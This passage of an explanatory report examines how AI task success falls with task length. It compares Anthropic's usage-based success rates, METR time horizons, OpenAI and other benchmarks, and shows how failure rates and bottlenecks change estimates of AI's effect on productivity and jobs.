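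Anthropic's data can't show which tendency is stronger because it doesn't include jobs that people never brought to Claude. Selection probably makes the overall success rates higher than they would be on a random sample of work, but it could make the decline either steeper or shallower.

Task selection probably also differs between the platforms. Anthropic suggests that API customers choose tasks that are easy to automate, while chat users choose ones that benefit from several rounds of revision. A company can test a prompt on a few examples and drop the project if the results are poor, so many unsuitable uses never become regular traffic. A chat user can find out whether Claude can do a task by asking it to, and if it fails, the attempt enters the sample.

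Selection also makes it hard to track progress. Suppose an older model succeeds at 80% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, and that easy requests make up four fifths of its work. Its overall rate is 72%. A new model succeeds at 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. Users notice, and soon three fifths of their requests are hard. The overall rate is still 72%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of request.

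Comparing requests within the same O*NET task wouldn't remove this problem, because users may bring harder versions of the same work. Human-only time would capture some of the added difficulty, but a job can become harder without taking longer. Appel and colleagues therefore warn that a more capable model might show no improvement on their chart.

Anthropic could separate the two influences by giving an old and a new model the same past requests. This would work for requests that Claude can answer in one reply, but less well for long conversations, because the user's later messages respond to what the older model wrote.

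Benchmarks have selection effects too. Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might within a year or two. The tasks also have to allow automatic scoring, and AI companies train their models extensively on work of that kind. Choosing tasks that are too hard for current models could make a horizon too short, while choosing tasks that can be scored automatically could make it too long. But METR's tasks stay the same when a new model arrives, so selection by users can't hide an improvement.

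### What an "effective" horizon means

Anthropic calls its measure an "effective task horizon" because it reflects Claude's abilities as well as which tasks users choose, how well they explain them and how they respond to mistakes. METR aims to measure what the AI can do alone. A task that Claude completes only because the user corrected its mistakes adds to Anthropic's success rate but is little evidence of the model's horizon in METR's sense.

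Each measure suits a different question. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system could carry out a long cyberattack without human guidance needs a test like METR's, because nobody can rely on users to avoid such tasks. Anthropic's rates are more useful to an economist who wants to know how much of the work people give to Claude gets done, because users' judgment and corrections are part of what the economist wants to measure.

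Both figures refer to human working time, not to how long Claude can work by itself. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a person can safely hand over every shorter task. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where errors are serious and hard to spot. On the METR-style curve above, a model with a 2-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less.

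### METR's measurements since late 2025

Anthropic quotes a time horizon of 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Kwa's January 2026 note gives the more precise figure of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that much too conservative.

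The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Intervals are this wide because the best models now succeed at most of METR's tasks, which leaves few failures for estimating the task length at which success drops to half. In January, METR (2026) had expanded the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, but only five of those 31 had measured human times. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning it had too few tasks the best models couldn't do.

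When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then, METR had much the same problem as Anthropic's chat figure, because the 50% point was near or beyond the end of the data. Anthropic's 19 hours would fall in the range that METR considers unreliable, and METR at least had some tasks of that length to test.

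Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's evidence is therefore much stronger on the speed of progress than on any one model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth from 2024.

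METR changed its tests again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from METR's evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where the work required judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to the required standard than models from a year before.

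The same month, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model substantially better at tasks with checkable results than Claude Fable 5.1, which is a much later model than Sonnet 4.5. METR based this judgment mainly on one demanding model-training task and on information from Anthropic.

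## What do the success rates change in estimates of jobs and productivity?

Anthropic had estimated that Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. Accounting for tasks Claude fails lowered the estimate to 1.2 points with chat data and 1.0 with API data. Anthropic also used the success rates to revise its measure of how much of each occupation's work Claude can do.

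### The estimate before failures

The 1.8-point figure comes from the November 2025 study in which Anthropic had Claude estimate how long tasks take with and without AI. The figure is an estimate of how much output per worker would rise if the whole US economy adopted AI of that quality over ten years.

For each O*NET task, Anthropic took the natural logarithm of the speedup, which is the time without AI divided by the time with it. Cutting an hour to ten minutes is a sixfold speedup, and its logarithm is about 1.79. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample counted as zero. Anthropic then weighted each task by its share of the country's wages:

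productivity gain = Σ (occupation's share of all wages × task's share of the occupation's time × log speedup)

The wage shares come from government data, and Claude estimated the time shares. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. A sixfold speedup on that task would contribute 0.23 × 1.79 (the natural log of 6), or 0.41. If programmers earned 1% of all wages, this speedup would raise national labor productivity by about 0.4% over the decade, or 0.04 points a year.

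The weights follow Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. Strictly, the theorem gives the gain in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, and Anthropic put that gain at 1.1 percentage points a year. The labor productivity figure is higher because Anthropic assumed that firms also invest in more equipment.

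US labor productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 2019, so the estimated gain would double that rate. Software developers contributed 19% of the gain, followed by general and operations managers at about 6% and marketing specialists and market researchers at 5%. Restaurants, construction and retail contributed little because few of their tasks appeared in the data. Anthropic presented the figure as an exercise rather than a forecast because it assumes that AI stops improving but spreads everywhere.

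### Multiplying by the success rate

In January, Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation with the larger samples and got 1.8 points from both chat and the API. API requests cover fewer kinds of work, which lowers the estimate, but their larger speedups raise it by about as much.

They then multiplied each task's log speedup by its success rate. A task with a log speedup of 1.79 and a 67% success rate counts as 1.20, or a 3.3-fold speedup. This adjustment produced the estimates of 1.2 points for chat and 1.0 for the API.

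The adjustment lowered the API estimate by 44% and the chat estimate by a third. Appel and colleagues write that it "roughly halves the implied gains," and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* also reported a halving. That is close for the API estimate but overstates the drop in the chat estimate.

Multiplying 1.8 by the overall success rates would give 1.2 points for chat and 0.9 for the API. Anthropic's API figure is higher because its calculation weights tasks by wages, while the overall success rate weights them by number of requests. The wage-weighted API success rate must be at least 51%, compared with 49% for all API records. This fits the earlier evidence that some of the most common API tasks have unusually low success rates.

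Even one extra percentage point of annual productivity growth would be a large effect. Appel and colleagues note that US productivity would then grow about as fast as it did around 2000.

### What does a failure cost?

Anthropic's rule may understate the time lost to failures. Suppose Claude cuts a 60-minute task to 10 minutes but fails a third of the time, and a person then redoes each failed task from scratch. The average time is 10 minutes plus a third of 60, or 30 minutes, which is a twofold speedup, compared with 3.3-fold under Anthropic's rule.

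The choice of rule matters most for complex tasks, which have both larger speedups and more failures. In chat, tasks whose prompts need 12 years of schooling had an average ninefold speedup, compared with twelvefold for those that need 16 years. Appel and colleagues allow for failures and still report larger gains for harder tasks.

The next table, which is this report's calculation rather than Anthropic's, applies five rules to those two speedups, assuming success rates of 69% and 66%.

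| Rule for failures | Speedup at 12 years of schooling | Speedup at 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 9 | 12 |
| Try again with Claude until it succeeds | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Anthropic's rule | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Predict which cases will fail and do those by hand | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Try Claude every time and redo failures by hand | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Harder tasks still show larger gains than easier ones under Anthropic's rule, but not if people have to do the failed work themselves. If a person redoes a third of the work at the old speed, the total time can't fall below a third of what it was, however fast Claude is. The twelvefold speedup on harder tasks then saves very little more time than the ninefold speedup on easier ones, and the slightly higher failure rate on harder tasks cancels out the difference.

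Appel and colleagues justify their rule by assuming that each task consists of smaller parts, only some of which suit AI. If workers use Claude only on the parts where it is effective, they waste no time on failed attempts, and the success rate represents the share of the work that gets faster.

But wasted attempts explain little of the difference. In the 60-minute example, a worker who knew in advance which cases would fail would still need 26.5 minutes on average, a 2.3-fold speedup. Anthropic's figure of 3.3 is higher mainly because Anthropic averages logarithms rather than minutes. This method is appropriate if people do more of a part when it gets faster, and if the extra output makes up for the slow parts. It overstates the time saved for someone who needs a fixed set of parts finished, such as the sections of a tax return.

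The loss from failure probably lies between the extremes in the table. A failed draft may still contain useful work, and a second attempt with a clearer prompt may take five minutes. But failures tend to recur on the same task, so the "try again" row is too optimistic. None of the rules includes the time spent checking successful answers or the damage from mistakes that nobody notices.

If every task were like the 60-minute example, redoing failed tasks by hand would cut the chat estimate from 1.8 points to about 0.7, while retrying them with Claude would cut it only to about 1.4. For the API, which has a 49% success rate, the corresponding estimates would be about 0.4 and 1.1. These figures are rough, but they differ enough that Anthropic would need to know what users do after a failure, as well as how often Claude fails, to estimate productivity.

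### Bottlenecks

Tasks that AI doesn't speed up can limit the gain from those it does. Appel and colleagues give the example of a teacher who prepares lessons faster with AI but spends as long as before in the classroom.

To allow for this, they combined the speedups within each occupation using a constant-elasticity formula:

occupation's speedup = (Σ *w* × *s*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *w* is a task's share of working time and *s* is its speedup, which is 1 if AI doesn't help. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks depend on one another and the slow ones become bottlenecks. When it is above 1, workers can specialize in the tasks that AI speeds up most. When it equals 1, the formula reduces to the original averaging of logarithms.

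Suppose a teacher spends half the day planning lessons and half teaching them, and AI makes planning six times faster. With an elasticity of 1, six times as many lesson plans and the same number of lessons count as a 2.45-fold rise in the teacher's productivity, which isn't believable for most schools.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the speedup is 1 / (0.5/6 + 0.5), or 1.71. A teacher who planned and taught the same lessons as before would get the same speedup, finishing eight hours of work in four hours and 40 minutes.

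The table compares this example with Anthropic's national estimates. The third column applies Anthropic's success rule to the planning task, assuming 67% success.

| Elasticity | Teacher's speedup, no failures | Teacher's speedup, 67% success | National estimate, no failures | National estimate, adjusted for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.54 | 0.7–0.9 points | 0.8 (chat), 0.6 (API) |
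| 1 | 2.45 | 1.82 | 1.8 points | 1.2 (chat), 1.0 (API) |
| 1.5 | 2.80 | 1.93 | 2.2–2.6 points | not quoted |

Failures matter much less when there are bottlenecks. At an elasticity of 0.5, adjusting for success lowers the national estimates by only about 0.1 percentage points, because unaided work already takes up most of the remaining time. The adjustments for success and bottlenecks therefore overlap, and subtracting both in full from 1.8 would count part of the loss twice.

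The formula also keeps fixed how working time is divided. If the teacher could move time freely from planning to teaching, the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would be about 2.0-fold rather than 1.71-fold. Anthropic's bottleneck estimates may therefore be somewhat low for jobs where workers can rearrange their day.

Nobody knows the right elasticity for AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, uses 0.5. It traces that value to an estimate based on three broad groups of occupations, and notes that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If 0.5 is about right, the estimates of 0.8 and 0.6 points are better guides than the more widely quoted 1.2 and 1.0.

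### Which tasks count?

The productivity estimate is even more sensitive to how Anthropic treats rare tasks. Appel and colleagues included only tasks with at least 200 records in a sample of a million. When they included every task with at least 15 conversations, the estimate before any adjustment rose from 1.8 to roughly 5 percentage points a year.

Rare tasks have such a large effect because the formula weights tasks by how much time workers spend on them, not by how often people bring them to Claude. If 15 people ask for help with a task that occupies millions of workers, the calculation assumes all those workers will eventually get the same speedup.

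Korinek and colleagues report that the November study found an average log gain of about 1.6 per task. A productivity increase of 1.8 points a year for ten years therefore implies that AI speeds up work accounting for about 11% of US wages. At 5 points a year, the share would be about 31%. In effect, the cutoff determines how much of the economy Claude can help with.

Appel and colleagues say they chose the 200-record cutoff because it reproduced the November result. It is also close to the earlier study's cutoff of 15 conversations out of 100,000. The choice makes the two estimates comparable, but it means their agreement on 1.8 points isn't independent confirmation. Moving the cutoff changes the estimate by about 3.2 points, more than five times the effect of adjusting the chat figure for success.

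### How much of a job can Claude do?

Anthropic's first report counted the tasks in each occupation that appeared in conversations with Claude. The share of occupations in which at least a quarter of tasks appeared rose from 36% in that report to 49% when Appel and colleagues combined data from all the reports. Some of this increase would have occurred even if use hadn't changed, because combining more samples can only add tasks to the count.

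A simple count treats every task as equally important and every attempt as a success. Appel and colleagues therefore introduced effective AI coverage, the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully:

effective AI coverage = Σ (task's share of working time × Claude's success rate on the task)

Tasks that don't appear in the chat data count as zero. The time shares combine Claude's estimates of hours with survey data on how often workers do each task.

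Data entry workers have one of the highest scores, although Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because one of those two, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up most of their time and has a high success rate. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but they score lower than that share would suggest because it doesn't cover the laboratory work that takes up most of their day.

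The next table illustrates the difference. The shares of tasks are Anthropic's, while the time shares and success rates are invented.

| Occupation | Share of tasks covered | Share of time on those tasks | Success rate | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry workers | 22% | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| Microbiologists | 50% | 20% | 70% | 14% |

The difference in this example comes almost entirely from the time shares. If both occupations had a 67% success rate, their scores would be 50% and 13%, with data entry still far ahead. A uniform success rate would lower every occupation's score by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Success rates can change the ranking only where they differ widely between tasks, so most of the reordering in Anthropic's results probably comes from its time estimates.

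Radiologists also rise because Claude has high success rates on their two main tasks, interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports on them. This result deserves particular caution because nobody checked Claude's success ratings against confirmed diagnoses, and some of the conversations may come from patients asking about their own scans.

Claude may also save little time in a job with high coverage. In the November study, Anthropic estimated a time saving of only 20% for checking diagnostic images, probably because experts already do it quickly. A radiologist could therefore have high effective coverage but gain little productivity from using Claude.

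### Does a conversation replace any work?

Effective coverage measures what Claude could do. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that what it implies for jobs depends on whether conversations replace or assist human work. They think Claude probably replaces some manual data entry. But when a conversation matches a teacher's task of giving a lecture, it is unclear whether any teacher spends less time lecturing.

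A student asking about photosynthesis could produce such a match with no teacher involved. The coverage measure uses the whole chat sample, but only 46% of those conversations were for work. Even at work, people may use Claude for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a market analysis for a minor decision. Claude might estimate that the analysis saved three hours, although nobody would have spent those hours on it.

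In March 2026, Anthropic addressed part of this problem with a measure called observed exposure, introduced in *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026). It counts a task only if language models could in principle speed it up and people use Claude for it enough in their work. The measure gives full weight to fully automated use and half weight to assistance.

By this measure, computer programmers are the most exposed occupation, at 75%, and data entry workers are at 67%. About 30% of US workers have no exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. But the criteria that Massenkoff and McCrory list don't include success rates, so the newer measure accounts for displacement better but no longer adjusts for failure. It also gives assistance half weight by convention, without estimating how many hours of work that assistance replaces.

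The study found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. Its method could have detected a difference of about one percentage point between those workers and workers with no exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations was about 14% lower than in 2022, though the drop was barely statistically significant. Those who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or returned to education.

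Replacing some of a job's tasks can also change the work that remains. Appel and colleagues estimated that the tasks Claude covers need an average of 14.4 years of schooling, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. Removing them would leave travel agents with more ticketing and payment collection and less trip planning. Property managers would instead lose some of their bookkeeping and keep more of their skilled work, such as negotiating contracts.

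This exercise removes a covered task entirely, even if Claude often fails at it. Since Claude fails more often on complex tasks, the exercise probably overstates how much skilled work would disappear. Appel and colleagues suggest that experts could become more valuable, because someone has to understand Claude's work and judge its quality. They also cite economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who argue that partial automation can raise workers' incomes by making the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable, at least until AI can do the whole job.

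### Are the time savings too large?

Economists have questioned the estimated time savings as well as the treatment of failures. *AI Economics* (2026), a website that compares productivity estimates, sets Anthropic's calculation against a much lower one by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. The site attributes the entire difference to the assumed gain per task, because both calculations use similar figures for the share of work that AI can affect. Acemoglu took his gains from controlled experiments, while Anthropic used Claude's estimates.

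Experiments generally find much smaller gains. Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reviews dozens of studies available by March 2026. In one, customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. In three trials covering nearly 5,000 software developers, those with an AI tool completed 26% more code changes. METR found that experienced developers working on familiar projects took 19% longer with AI, even though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

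These results aren't directly comparable with Claude's estimate of a roughly sixfold speedup on a typical task. Most of the studies used older models, and some measured output across a whole job, including work where AI was little help. But Claude's estimates leave out most of the time people spend checking and revising its answers after a conversation ends. Anthropic acknowledged that this probably makes the estimated time savings too large.

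Anthropic's later work uses much smaller gains. Korinek and colleagues set the log gain for mid-2026 at 0.30 to 0.45, a speedup of roughly 1.35 to 1.57 times, based on trials and evidence from leading firms. That is about a quarter of the log gain of 1.6 implied by Claude conversations. Using these values in the November calculation would reduce the 1.8 points to between 0.3 and 0.5, without any separate adjustment for success. Trials measure what people finish with AI, so their gains already include much of the effect of failure, and multiplying them by Claude's success rate would count that effect twice.

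The gains may also be less widespread than the calculation assumes. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, says in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) that, apart from coding agents, AI companies haven't built a product that meaningfully raises productivity for most white-collar workers. Software developers account for 19% of the gain, so if only they benefited, the original estimate would fall to about 0.3 points a year.

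National statistics don't settle the argument. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested six measures of industries' exposure to AI, including one built from about two million Claude conversations. None predicted which industries' productivity accelerated through 2024. Luck attributes the recent national acceleration mainly to firms shedding workers they had kept on after the pandemic.

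Other economists read the national figures differently. Imas reports that Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman, both previously skeptical, see signs of AI in the revised productivity data. But he also cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which more than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Luck acknowledges that his result rules out only effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024. The Claude models in Anthropic's study did not exist then, and the study's estimates assume universal adoption, which was still far off in 2026. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it in 10% of the instances of those tasks. With their log gains of 0.30 to 0.45, AI would have raised total factor productivity by 0.25% to 0.4% altogether, which would be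 very hard to detect in industry data.

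## Do other tests of success show the same decline?

In the other tests that record task length, success also falls as tasks get longer. It falls steeply for research tasks at OpenAI and gradually for ordinary text-based work. Newer models generally succeed more often than older ones, but nobody has repeated Anthropic's January measurement, so the improvement in everyday Claude use is unknown.

### Verified success in Claude Code

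Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code used a stricter standard of success. It covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user sent about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, such as editing a file or running a command. Claude judged each session as a whole, which avoids a problem with the January API data, where a single step could count as a complete record.

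Anthropic used one classifier to judge from the transcript whether the person had achieved their goal, and another to look for evidence of success, such as passing tests, committed code, or the user's confirmation that the result worked. It counted a session as a "verified" success only if Claude judged it successful and found at least one piece of hard evidence.

People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, and people in other occupations in about 26%. In sessions that added or changed code, the rates were 34% and 29%. When partial successes counted and no evidence was required, the rates were 89% and 88%.

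The verified rates are far below the 61% success rate for software requests in the January chat data, but this doesn't mean that Claude did worse in Claude Code, because a session that leaves no evidence of success isn't counted as a verified success. If someone asks how a program works, reads a good explanation and closes the window, there is nothing to test or save. About 14% of sessions were for planning or exploring, and another 13% produced analysis or prose, so many good sessions may have left no such evidence. The true rate of full success in coding sessions probably lies between the verified rate and the much higher rate that includes partial success.

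Requiring evidence makes it harder for Claude to judge work successful merely because it looks right. A passing test means the program has been run. But tests catch only the mistakes they check for, and Claude may have written the tests itself.

The study doesn't report success by task length. Verified success would be a poor way to compare short and long tasks, because a two-hour repair is more likely to end with a test or saved code than a two-minute question is. The verified rate could rise with length even if Claude did equally well on short and long tasks.

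### Why expertise complicates the comparison

Anthropic examined how success varied with the user's expertise. Claude rated each user from novice to expert on the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce.

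The rates below compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, from people in the same broad occupational group. A session "hit trouble" if it contained clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user.

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate users and above | 28–33% | 91–92% |
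| Novices, after hitting trouble | 4% | 60% |
| Experts, after hitting trouble | 15% | about 80% |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. Novices also abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Part of the gap in verified success comes from how Anthropic defined expertise and success. Asking Claude to run tests can raise a user's expertise rating, and the test results also count as evidence of success. The gap in partial success, about 14 points, is a better guide because partial success doesn't require such evidence. But Claude made both ratings from the same transcript, so a smooth conversation could still raise both.

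In expert sessions, each prompt typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and about 600 words in novice sessions. If experts also bring longer tasks, their higher success rate would partly hide any decline in success as tasks get longer. Anthropic's March data on longer-term users suggested the same problem.

METR, one of the three outside groups in Anthropic's spring 2026 pilot, is studying time saved, so it has no success rates to compare with January's. Its work may eventually help measure task length, however. According to Anthropic's appendix, METR's sample consisted of Claude Code conversations from a period that included a model release. METR also checked Claude's estimates of task length against known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and Anthropic reports that the two were correlated. This gives some further support for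 using Claude's estimates to rank programming tasks by length.

### Does success still fall as tasks get longer?

The most direct comparison is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which uses tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

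A follow-up in November with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates from it:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
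| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did much better in October than in March, but they still succeeded less often on the longer tasks. The difference was 10 points in March and 11 in October.

Converting success rates into odds, the number of successes for each failure, makes this decline easier to compare with others. A 46% success rate means odds of 46 to 54, or 0.85. The next table shows the estimated fall in odds when a task takes twice as long. The OpenAI estimates are based on its two time bands, and the others on each study's slopes or success rates.

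| Tasks | Who judged success | Fall in odds when length doubles |
|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark | mostly automatic scoring | 43–50% |
| OpenAI research tasks, March 2026 | AI agent | 50% |
| OpenAI research tasks, October 2026 | AI agent | 37% |
| Anthropic API, November 2025 | Claude | about 16% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Claude | about 9% |
| Text-based work, Mertens and colleagues | experienced workers | about 8% |

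The API figure is an average from half an hour to six hours, and it depends on the shape of the curve. Anthropic's straight line falls by about 10 points between three and six hours, almost the same as the drop between OpenAI's two bands. The difference between the API and OpenAI's data is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and an AI system judged the outcomes, as in Anthropic's data, but the decline was about as steep as on METR's benchmark. User choice and AI judges therefore don't always produce a gentle decline, so the kind of work probably explains some of why Anthropic's was gentler. METR and OpenAI both study technical work that agents do alone, while Claude.ai conversations range from recipes to contracts.

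Human help probably explains some of it too. OpenAI found that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report involved at least one human intervention. Agents also needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Counting assisted successes would therefore raise the success rate most for long tasks.

In the March figures, if half of all successes on the longer tasks had needed help, the total success rate on those tasks would have been 26% rather than 13%. If a third of successes on the shorter tasks had needed help, their total rate would have been about 35% rather than 23%. The odds of success would then fall by about a third from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, instead of by half. This fits Anthropic's explanation that success declines gently in chat because users correct mistakes along the way.

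### A gentle decline without conversation

Mertens and colleagues found an equally gentle decline when models received no corrections, so human correction can't be the whole explanation. They tested 41 language models on 12,078 examples of work, drawn from more than 6,600 O*NET tasks. People with experience in the relevant job rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would view it. A score of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits.

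The decline may be gentle partly because of how the team chose tasks. The team used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to screen out tasks on which a language model was unlikely to save at least 10% of a worker's time. Each example also had to fit into a written prompt, which would make it harder to include long tasks that depend on knowing a company's files and history, or on fixing one problem before the next appears.

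Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the decline comes only from differences between kinds of work, which wasn't possible with Anthropic's January charts. They used ratings of individual answers and controlled for factors such as occupation, the evaluator's background and the model. A tenfold increase in task length still lowered success by roughly 4 to 6 points, compared with 6.6 without controls.

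However, in about half of the job families, which are broad groups of occupations, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of length on success from zero. In the others, success fell by 3.5 to 9.7 points for a tenfold increase in length.

The kind of work often mattered more. Average success ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. At OpenAI, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. That 54-point gap is about five times the gap between OpenAI's two time bands. The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of the kind of work, because it uses the best and worst categories, which may also differ in length. But in the January chat data, success also varied much more between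 kinds of request than between levels of schooling.

An overall length limit is therefore a poor guide to which tasks to delegate. An OpenAI researcher would learn more from knowing that a task involves monitoring a training run than from knowing whether it would take three hours or six.

### What happens under a stricter standard?

A stricter standard might be expected to make the decline steeper, since a longer piece of work offers more chances for a small mistake. Mertens and colleagues found no sign of this. They calculated success at three levels of quality:

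| Standard, with no edits needed | Average success | Approximate fall for a tenfold increase in length |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 6.6 points |
| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% | 6.5 points |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 4 points |

The higher standards greatly reduced the success rate, but the decline with length stayed about the same or became less steep. However, the evaluators gave each answer a single overall score, so a standard that failed any answer with one wrong figure could have a different effect.

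*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard closer to that one. Its 77 everyday tasks require an AI agent to search the live web and deliver a finished result, such as a product comparison, a travel plan or a spreadsheet. In one task, the agent must recommend one to three studio apartments, calculate every monthly cost correctly and support each rent quote with the property's own listing.

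Software checks the arithmetic and file structure, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model serving as judge, compares the agent's factual claims with the web pages the agent cites. GPT-5.4 then scores each part of the result from 1 to 5 using written criteria. To pass, an agent needs at least 85% overall and no score below 3. On a sample of 72 scored parts, GPT-5.4 agreed with human evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

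Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both much newer than Sonnet 4.5, had the highest pass rate, 54.55% (42 of the 77 tasks). Across all 23 combinations of model, software and settings, agents passed 32.3% of the time. A group of four high-scoring systems lost points on 57% of the parts, but they lost only one point in 72% of those cases, so results that didn't pass may still have been useful.

Huang and colleagues didn't report how long the tasks would take a person, so the benchmark can't show whether success falls as tasks get longer. Opus 5.5 passed eight of 16 lookup tasks and nine of 13 tasks that required a custom tool or document. The second type had a higher pass rate even though it probably takes a person longer, but with so few tasks, two or three different results would remove the gap.

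The benchmark also shows how much a judge's access to evidence can affect scores. On the same 50 saved attempts, a judge that used a single general prompt gave an average score of 61%, while the full system, with its source checks and detailed criteria, gave 50%. In one case, Opus 5.5 suggested that a bookstore reward customers for referrals with anything from a public thank-you to store credit, but the page it cited mentioned only the thank-you.

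Anthropic's January classifier would have had trouble detecting that kind of error because its only input was the transcript. The 11-point difference can't be used directly to correct Anthropic's figures, since one study averages scores and the other counts successes. But it makes it more plausible that the classifier overstated success, especially on tasks that depend on outside facts.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the work of their own staff at Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. They applied a different kind of strict standard, the one they expect employees to meet. The tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, required models to gather context and use software. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available credit. That figure includes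 credit for partly finished work, so it isn't the share of tasks completed.

A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. The two models in the title were at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

### Has success risen since November 2025?

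Newer models can succeed more often at every task length and still do worse on longer tasks than on shorter ones. Mertens and colleagues found that success fell with task length at almost the same rate for leading models from 2023–2024 and from 2025, but the newer models did better on both short and long tasks. OpenAI's figures for 2026 look similar, with gains of 23 points on the shorter tasks and 22 on the longer ones.

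OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed the kinds of tasks they gave to agents, and its September report supports this concern. Researchers were delegating more long and high-level work, which would tend to lower the overall success rate. They were also using agents much more to monitor training runs, which would tend to raise it because that is the kind of work with the 79% success rate.

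A change in the mix of tasks could produce a large increase by itself. If agents' success rates stayed at 70% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 22% to 60% would raise overall success from about 23% to 46%. Such a large shift within one time band in seven months seems unlikely, so better agents probably account for much of the gain, but OpenAI's figures can't show how much.

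Anthropic has a similar figure for its own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. This figure is a share of all work, not a success rate, so it can rise because Claude succeeds more often, because staff give it more tasks, or both.

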